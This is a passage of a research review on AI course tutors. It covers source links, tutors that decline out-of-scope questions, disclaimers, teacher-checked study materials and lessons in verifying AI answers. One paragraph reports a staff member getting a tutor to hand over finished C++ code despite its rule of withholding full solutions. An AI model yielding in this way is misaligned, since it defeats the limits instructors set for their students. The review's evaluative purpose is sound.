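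Logs from a mathematics tutor give a rough idea of how often students open optional features while doing homework. In the field study in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), students opened a screen for follow-up questions on 14 of the 140 occasions when they saw a result (10.0%). They opened a card offering a similar practice question 8 times out of 93 (8.6%) and started the practice question 4 times. The researchers found that students used the tutor in bursts to get through homework rather than as a calm daily place to learn.

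Neither feature linked to a source, and students might be more willing to open a slide than to start an extra exercise. But if they opened sources for 10% of answers, that would be well below the 22% at which links began to reduce the number of accepted errors in the earlier invented example. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link in about a quarter of the responses that had one, even though they had no other work waiting.

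A single large course could produce much better evidence. Suppose a tutor gives 2,217 answers, as Alan did, and teaching assistants later find that 10% of them, about 222, were wrong. If students usually open links in 10% of answers, this sample would have a good chance of revealing a difference of 6 percentage points in how often they open links in right and wrong answers. Researchers would need somewhat more data, because answers to the same student are not independent. About ten of Alan's users asked 50 or more questions each, and together they asked at least 23% of the total.

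Such a log should also record how long the source stayed open and what the student did next. A student who opens a slide for two seconds and copies the answer has probably not checked the answer against the slide, while one who reads for a minute and then asks the tutor about a contradiction almost certainly has.

### Separating the link from the rest of the course tutor

A course tutor differs from a general chatbot in several ways, any of which could raise trust. The table lists the main differences and, for each, a comparison that could isolate its effect.

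| Feature | Why a student might trust the tutor more | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the source | The student can see where the answer came from | The same answers with and without links |
| Fit with the course | The answer uses the lecturer's terms, methods and level | Correct answers written in the course's terms or another textbook's, all with links |
| Instructor's endorsement | The lecturer built or recommended the tutor | The same tutor introduced by the lecturer or by an outside company |
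| Narrow scope | The tutor declines when it has no material | The same tutor with and without permission to answer other questions |
| Control over sources | The student chose the documents | The same documents chosen by the student or by somebody else |

The Beacon study has the clearest evidence that answers need to suit the course and the student's level, whether or not they link to sources. Before trying Beacon, students said which resources helped them most. One preferred the module's own materials because AI and YouTube often introduce "things we haven't yet been taught". Another had found ChatGPT hard to use at first because its solutions were above the student's level. Adding links to ChatGPT's answers would not have solved either problem.

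Students interviewed after using Beacon said they trusted it because they could see where the information came from and because it stayed within what the module taught. Every answer had both qualities, so their accounts cannot show how much each contributed. Some also valued being directed to the right slide or session because it saved them from searching the course website. A link can therefore be useful even to someone who never doubts the answer.

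Teachers may have strongly endorsed the tutors in all these studies. Thesen built NeuroBot TA and taught the course. Students joined Alan with a code from their instructor, who could read their questions and the answers. At Bristol, the researchers had written the six clinical guides, regularly taught the students and helped to write their exam questions, which gave students a practical reason to trust answers from the guides.

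NeuroBot TA's results may not depend on links. Thesen says students trusted it because they appreciated knowing that its answers were grounded in their course materials, but a lecturer could tell them that without providing links. To test whether visible citations add anything, researchers would have to tell all students where the answers come from and show citations to only half.

A difference in average ratings would probably be too small to detect in one course. On a five-point scale, 5% of the range is 0.2 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers need nearly 400 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With the 40 people who answered Alan's survey, split into two groups of 20, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more.

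Randomly hiding the links on half of each student's answers would use the data more efficiently, since researchers could compare how the same student responds to answers with and without links. Alan already lets students rate individual responses and ask for new ones. But students would soon notice that some answers lacked links, and might distrust those answers more than if none had links.

### Who uses the tutor and who answers the survey

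Students who most distrust AI may never try a course tutor, even though the question of restoring trust applies most to them. Of the 453 students in Alan's course, 202 did not register. Some may not have needed help, while others may have preferred ChatGPT or refused to use any AI. A survey of users cannot distinguish these groups or show whether linked sources would have persuaded the students who doubted AI.

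Low response rates also weaken the evidence. Alan's 40 responses came from about 9% of the class, and 3% of the students invited took part in the Bristol study. People who liked a tool are often more willing to discuss it. Respondents gave Alan an average helpfulness rating of 4.0, but if the other 211 registered students had given it an average of 3.0, the average among all registered students would be about 3.2. NeuroBot TA's survey is much stronger in this respect because three-quarters of the students completed it.

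The researchers at Dartmouth, Bath Spa and Toronto also had an interest in the results, because they were evaluating tutors they had built themselves. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that their interest in AI may have led them to read the students' comments favourably. Two of them taught these students, who might therefore have given favourable reports, so the interviewers explicitly asked for negative views. They add that they cannot attribute students' opinions of NotebookLM to retrieval alone, because the product has many other features.

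Comparisons with earlier years or other courses do not solve these problems. Seshadri and colleagues found that the course's discussion forum had about as many posts per student as in the year before Alan, and suggest that students used the tutor in addition to human help. But other things may have changed between the two years, such as the assignments and the chatbots students already had. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, observes that instructors' decisions about AI are related to their characteristics, their institutions and the courses they teach. For example, an instructor motivated enough to build a tutor may also write clearer slides and answer more questions.

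KITE, the algorithms tutor, has no results from students yet. Jain and colleagues had a language model play the student, answer questions, receive KITE's feedback and try again. The first answer was not correct in 27 interactions, and experts judged the second answer better in 24 of them. This suggests that the feedback contained usable guidance. The test did not measure trust, and Jain and colleagues say that a trial with real students is the necessary next step.

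Jain and colleagues' automatic tests show why students should not judge a course tutor by its sources alone. On 58 questions, a judging model rated 85% of the statements in KITE's answers as supported by the retrieved passages, but the answers scored only 0.45 out of 1 for factual agreement with the instructors' reference answers. Jain and colleagues believe the second measure penalizes correct answers that use different wording or add detail, which is likely. But a well-supported answer can also leave out the point an instructor wanted.

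### When the tutor refuses to answer

The main drawback students report is that a tutor confined to its sources declines questions they consider reasonable. Jain and colleagues cite the Dartmouth research, in which 36.8% of students were frustrated by NeuroBot TA's limits, but do not state whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those who named a drawback. They also note that adoption fell from one class to the next. Thesen describes a fundamental tradeoff, since the limits that build trust also make the tutor less useful.

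One Beacon user called it "slightly useless" as soon as a question went beyond the module. Beacon also withheld complete solutions so that students would work them out, which some found just as frustrating. Declining to answer without a source is meant to avoid unsupported answers, and withholding code the tutor could write is meant to make students think, but both give a student in a hurry a reason to use ChatGPT instead.

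Beacon's restrictions did not always hold, either. When a staff member asked it to adapt its outline of a solution, it produced the finished C++ code. A tutor like this can annoy students who accept its limits while giving full answers to those who know how to get around them.

According to Dartmouth, a course tutor's limited scope might push students towards general chatbots, and students and staff who tried Beacon made the same prediction. Most of Beacon's participants already used general AI tools for programming, so switching would have taken almost no effort. Nobody in these studies tracked whether students actually switched.

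Students can receive more wrong answers if a course tutor's refusals lead them to abandon it than if they take only the declined questions elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a student has 100 questions, and the course tutor answers 80 of them, 4 wrongly, and declines the other 20. If the student takes those 20 to a general chatbot that is wrong 15% of the time, the student receives 3 more wrong answers, for a total of 7. If the student abandons the course tutor and asks the chatbot all 100 questions, the total is 15. An audit of the course tutor would find 4 errors in either case.

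Some refusals are easy to prevent. Students asked both NeuroBot TA and Alan about practical matters such as office hours, and Thesen recommends adding documents on course logistics to the collection. Better search would prevent other refusals, because a tutor sometimes declines a question that its materials answer, as Shapiro and Lindemann found with CourseChat. Thesen also advises introducing the tutor early and explaining its limits clearly.

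For the remaining questions, Thesen and Park are exploring a tutor that would answer more broadly but mark the answers based on course materials as highly reliable. This could keep students from leaving, and it would show them which answers have no course source. Because a tutor can misread a correct slide, "based on lecture 6" is a more cautious label than "highly reliable", and it also shows students where to look.

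### Acceptance and learning

Students may accept and use a tutor without learning more from it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from materials each instructor had chosen. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly assigned some in each group to have the tutor in their sections.

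Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, Liu and colleagues estimate a less certain loss of 0.29 standard deviations (p < 0.10). The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college as for other students.

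Students with access also used the rest of the course less. In the same-course comparison, their page views on the course website fell by 0.37 standard deviations, their active days by 0.51, and their recorded participation in activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes by 0.90. Some of this is harmless, since a student can ask the tutor for a deadline instead of looking it up. But designers often hope that a course tutor will lead students back to the course materials, and these figures are evidence against that.

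The trial compared course sections that had the tutor with sections that did not, so it cannot show whether the linked sources themselves helped or harmed. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while only 11.3% involved practice or test preparation. A student who gets a correct, well-sourced solution may still skip the work that would have taught them to solve the problem.

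Other tutors have had better results. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts the university trial with a study in which a little AI-powered maths practice showed some promise for struggling middle school pupils. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial with 7,200 students in which AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes improved results in supervised, in-person exams. Student satisfaction did not change, so course evaluations would not have shown the benefit.

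People can also rate a tool more highly without learning more from it. In the experiment by Taneja and colleagues, people found the text-only chatbot more engaging and easier to use than a plain textbook search. But they averaged 6.55 out of 10 on the test, while those who had only the search tool averaged 6.77, and the difference was not significant.

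## Warnings, named human checkers and teaching students to verify

A link leaves the checking to students, and many never open it. Designers and teachers have tried other remedies, which differ mainly in who does the checking. They include warnings in the tutor's replies, materials that a teacher checks in advance, and lessons in how to check.

### A tutor that warned students about its own mistakes

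*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings on 199 students in a databases course at a Canadian university in March and April 2024. The students first answered a difficult question alone, with five options, more than one of which could be right. They could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

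For a random half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify the information because the tutor might lack the full context. The researchers also had each student read one of three texts before using the tutor: the full instructions given to the model, a short summary of its goals, or an unrelated text. Each text was paired with both disclaimer conditions, making six groups.

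The tutor handled the question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after consulting it, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Those who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who did not. The difference, about 0.27 standard deviations, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw disclaimers also made slightly fewer changes to their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26), but chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.19).

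Bo and colleagues are suitably cautious in their abstract, where they conclude that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" overreliance, but they later write that disclaimers improved performance, which is more than these results can support. Because the tutor's advice lowered scores on average, anything that made students ignore it would have helped. The experiment cannot show whether a disclaimer would also discourage students from following good advice.

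The disclaimers did not significantly change how much students said they trusted the tutor. Reading the model's instructions or goals did not significantly affect scores, but students who saw the full instructions gained less confidence from the tutor's bad advice than those who read the unrelated text.

When asked, students said they wanted the tutor to be reliable or at least easier to check. Some suggested citations to the textbook or a web page. Others wanted their professor to guarantee the answers, and one wanted exam mistakes to count against the tutor instead of the student.

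### Later tests of warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), by a team that included the classroom study's lead author, tested a similar disclaimer on both good and bad advice. In the online study, 400 US adults each answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw GPT-4o's advice and could revise their answers. The analysis covered only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

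On the logic questions, people without a disclaimer adopted 66% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice. People with a disclaimer adopted 71% and 44%, so the gap grew from 10 points to 27. The researchers' measure, the ratio of the two rates, improved significantly (p = 0.04). Designers would hope for this result, since people became more selective without becoming more suspicious in general.

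However, the disclaimer did not significantly improve that ratio on the bean estimates. Neither did highlighting uncertain words or leaving out the final answer so that people had to work it out. The logic result also depends on just two questions. The researchers expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it.

A trial with medical students found that a warning had no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. Half the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

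Kiyak and colleagues suggest that these students already trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to lower their trust further. The low rate of change fits that explanation, but the estimate of the warning's effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is consistent with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, the trial measured how far students yielded to the advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad.

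A warning may prompt some students to think harder about a problem they can reason through, as in the logic questions, but it does not give them the knowledge to judge an answer.

### Study materials that a teaching assistant had checked

Some students in the databases course wanted a teacher to vouch for the answers. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a compulsory first-year economics course that did something close to this at a UK business school. The course covered five weeks of microeconomics, then five of macroeconomics, and a single exam gave 50 marks to each half.

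In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer loaded slides, readings and assessment guidance into Google's NotebookLM, which produced a ten-minute podcast, a set of frequently asked questions, and a study guide with practice questions and model answers for each week's topic. The course's graduate teaching assistant then compared everything with the source documents, checking details such as whether definitions matched the slides and whether the documents supported the quiz answers. If a section was vague or off target, the teaching assistant revised the prompts or regenerated the section. Students received the materials with the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the teaching assistant's name.

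Microeconomics had no such materials that year, and neither half had them the year before. Each year had a different group of 85 students, for a total of 170 students and 340 marks.

| Half of the course | Average mark, 2023/24 | Average mark, 2024/25 | Students below 30 marks, 2023/24 | Students below 30 marks, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6 | 16 |
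| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25 only) | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20 | 9 |

Dang and Nguyen compare these figures using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the half with the new materials and subtracts the change in the half without them. The average macroeconomics mark rose by 0.73 and the average microeconomics mark fell by 1.61, so the estimate is 0.73 − (−1.61), or 2.34 marks out of 50. The method assumes that, without the new materials, both halves would have changed by the same amount. Most of the 2.34 marks comes from the fall in microeconomics. The rise in macroeconomics was not significant on its own, and the researchers describe the result as protection from a decline.

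The same calculation applies to students who scored below 30 marks, or 60%, the boundary for an upper-second-class result, which many UK employers and postgraduate programmes require. Their number fell by 11 in macroeconomics and rose by 10 in microeconomics. The difference of 21 students is 24.7% of a class of 85, which gives the estimated fall of 24.7 percentage points. Nearly half of that fall again comes from worse results in microeconomics.

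The gains were almost entirely at the bottom of the class. The estimated gain was 11 marks at the 10th percentile and close to zero from the 30th percentile upwards. The estimated gain of 8.9 marks in the bottom fifth of marks accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain, so the average depends heavily on a few low marks. When Dang and Nguyen removed the five students with the lowest macroeconomics marks in the first year, the estimated average gain fell to 1.56 marks and was no longer significant. The fall in the share of students below 60% shrank only to 20.7 points and remained significant.

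These "weaker students" are those who scored low in that half of the exam. The study had no measure of students' ability from before the course, and the bottom fifth of one year contains different people from the bottom fifth of the next.

### Judgement burden

Dang and Nguyen explain the pattern by "judgement burden", the expertise and effort a learner needs to separate usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. The burden depends on how much the output varies in quality and on who has to check it. Checking an AI explanation takes subject knowledge, time and confidence, and struggling students have the least of all three. Stronger students should therefore gain more from AI when students do the checking, but weaker students can use the material without that burden if a teacher checks it first.

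A link removes only part of this burden, and very little of it if the student finds the linked lecture slide as confusing as the tutor's explanation.

The economics study is consistent with this account but does not confirm it, because the macroeconomics students received the checking and the extra materials together. Podcasts that students can pause and replay might help those who struggle to follow lectures in a second language, no matter who made the podcasts. Answering practice questions from memory improves retention, which could also raise low marks. To isolate the value of checking, researchers would need a group that received the same AI materials unchecked. Dang and Nguyen predict that weaker students in such a group would gain less or nothing, but acknowledge that their data do not test this.

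Students may also have shifted their revision from microeconomics to macroeconomics because the macroeconomics materials were better. That would produce the pattern in the table without anyone learning more overall. The researchers reply that such a shift would have weakened the correlation between marks in the two halves, which instead rose from 0.28 to 0.48. This reply is weak because the rise was not significant, and the drop in microeconomics makes a shift in revision hard to dismiss.

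One half of the second exam might also have been harder by accident. Nobody could have adjusted the questions to suit the materials, because the examiner had written both years' papers at the same time, before the materials existed.

### Whether students trust the system or a person

After the exam, a research assistant with no role in teaching or marking interviewed or collected feedback from 36 students, chosen to vary in results, language background and paid work. The research assistant took notes instead of recording, so the quotations are close to the students' words but not exact.

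Many of the students were doubtful at first. One had seen ChatGPT get summaries wrong, and another opened the frequently asked questions expecting to find something silly. A person's involvement reassured them. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", said a student called Matteo in the study, meaning his graduate teaching assistant. Grace took the materials seriously when she saw the name of someone she had spoken to in tutorials.

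Some students who used the Canadian tutor reasoned similarly. One would not trust its output unless the professor guaranteed it, and another would use it mainly because the instructor had approved it. But an instructor can approve a tutor without reading any of its answers, whereas the teaching assistant had read every page the economics students received. A student who hears only that a teacher vouches for a tool may not notice the difference. Dang and Nguyen suspect that a stranger's name would reassure students less, which a trial could test by changing only the name.

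They also conclude that the label did not stop students from checking, but their own quotations suggest otherwise. Leila had been listening for mistakes and then "relaxed and actually learned". Ravi could concentrate on understanding instead of fact-checking. Hamza, the main example of continued scrutiny, became "more critical, not less", but had stopped asking whether the material was right and started asking deeper questions about it. That is good studying, but it would not catch a wrong definition. Freya did show a concern for checking beyond the course, by asking whether a friend had compared a ChatGPT summary with the original.

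Students can reasonably check less after a competent person has checked for them. The danger is that the label naming that person may stay on after the checking becomes careless. AI material takes almost no effort to produce, so there can easily be more of it than a teacher has time to read. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. Without that record, students who have learned to check less when they see a familiar name would have no sign that the checking had got worse.

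### Teaching students to check

Schools are already teaching students to question AI. Mary McVee, a professor of literacy education at the University at Buffalo, recommends that students open a chatbot's links and check whether they support its answer, according to *What students should check before trusting an AI answer*, a December 2026 report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. New York City introduced AI literacy lessons for high school students in the 2026–27 school year. Evidence that such lessons help students catch errors is limited.

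A short text can make students less discerning. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles with solutions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

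| Text | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Limits and advice included | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

Pupils who read about ChatGPT's limits rejected significantly more right solutions, but the drop in wrong solutions accepted was not significant. They became more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, though with so few pupils that apparent decline could be chance. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had rushed through the longer text. Excluding careless readers from only one group should have made the text look more effective than it was, but it still did not clearly help.

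Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils discussed faulty AI answers, predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, and revised prompts that failed. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem and left important details out of half the prompts, which usually led to poor answers.

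Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the other group (27.9%). Their judgments of whether an answer was correct also differed more between complete and incomplete prompts, as they should have. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other group.

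Scheduling decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and two days is too soon to know whether the habits last. The workshop taught pupils to spot answers that were vague or missed the point, but Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts against other sources, which is the skill pupils need to use a linked source. Pupils' answers to questionnaires about their trust in AI and its usefulness did not predict what they did.

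Lateral reading means leaving a web page to look for information about it on other sites. According to *Althea* (2026), teaching this strategy for ordinary web pages has improved students' use of it and their accuracy, although they still rely on weak signs of credibility. Lateral reading would help a student judge whether an AI tutor has linked to a poor website. It is less useful for a lecture slide, where the source is sound and the student needs to notice that the tutor has misread it.

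Colson and Ballard have designed lessons to teach that second skill. Medical students split an answer into claims, decide what kind of evidence each needs and how much is at stake, read the evidence, and record whether to rely on the claim. If the answer has links, they read the original passage instead of the tutor's paraphrase. Splitting the answer is meant to stop students from confirming one sentence and then trusting the sentences around it. Colson and Ballard provide worksheets and practice cases but no results from students.

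There still seems to be no trial that teaches students to open a tutor's links and then counts the errors they catch. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) includes part of what such a trial would need. It sorts students' descriptions of how they verify AI answers, before and after the demonstrations, and distinguishes students who check the sources an AI cites from those who ask the AI to check itself or who solve the problem again themselves. These descriptions are self-reports, not records of which links students opened.

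Even long training leaves people vulnerable to AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians given suggestions with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

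### Who does the checking, and what it costs

| Remedy | Who checks | Main cost | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked source | The student, one answer at a time | About a minute per question for adults who opened links | Adults accepted 68% of wrong answers with links and 78% without |
| Warning | The student, without further help | Almost nothing | Better choices on two logic questions, no effect on medical students |
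| Named checker | A teacher, before release | About 30 minutes for each week's materials | Fewer low marks, but extra materials may explain it |
| Lessons in checking | The student, after training | Two hours of class time, then time for every check | More follow-up questions two days later |

The teaching assistant's work took little time per student because everyone used the same materials. The assistant estimated that producing and checking them took about 2.5 hours over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. If each student had instead checked 20 claims at one minute per claim, the checking would have taken more than 28 hours in total, and the students who knew least would have caught the fewest errors.

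The saving disappears when an AI tutor writes a new answer for every student. Alan, the Toronto programming tutor, answered 2,217 queries in one course. At two minutes each, checking those answers would take a teacher about 74 hours, and students would have to wait for their replies. Human tutors approved every message in the LearnLM trial in UK schools, but few courses can afford to staff a chatbot that way. It would be cheaper for a teacher to check answers to the most common questions once and let the tutor reuse them, adding source links to its other answers.

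Links could also help the teacher. NotebookLM worked from a fixed set of documents, so the teaching assistant only had to check each statement against those documents, not the wider economics literature. Attaching a passage to each claim would make that check faster, and a teaching assistant is better able than a first-year student to see when a passage does not support the claim.

A second AI could do the checking at almost no cost, but people may then fall out of practice. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news items much more accurately while an AI helped them. Their accuracy without the AI, measured right after they had used it, fell over four weeks, though tiredness within each session may explain part of the fall. MIT News reports a distinction between AIs that "tell" people the answer, which are more likely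 to make them dependent, and AIs that "ask" questions, which are better at engaging them in learning. A tutor that asks might show a student the cited passage and have them decide whether it supports the answer. This would slow the student down, but it would make opening the source part of the lesson.
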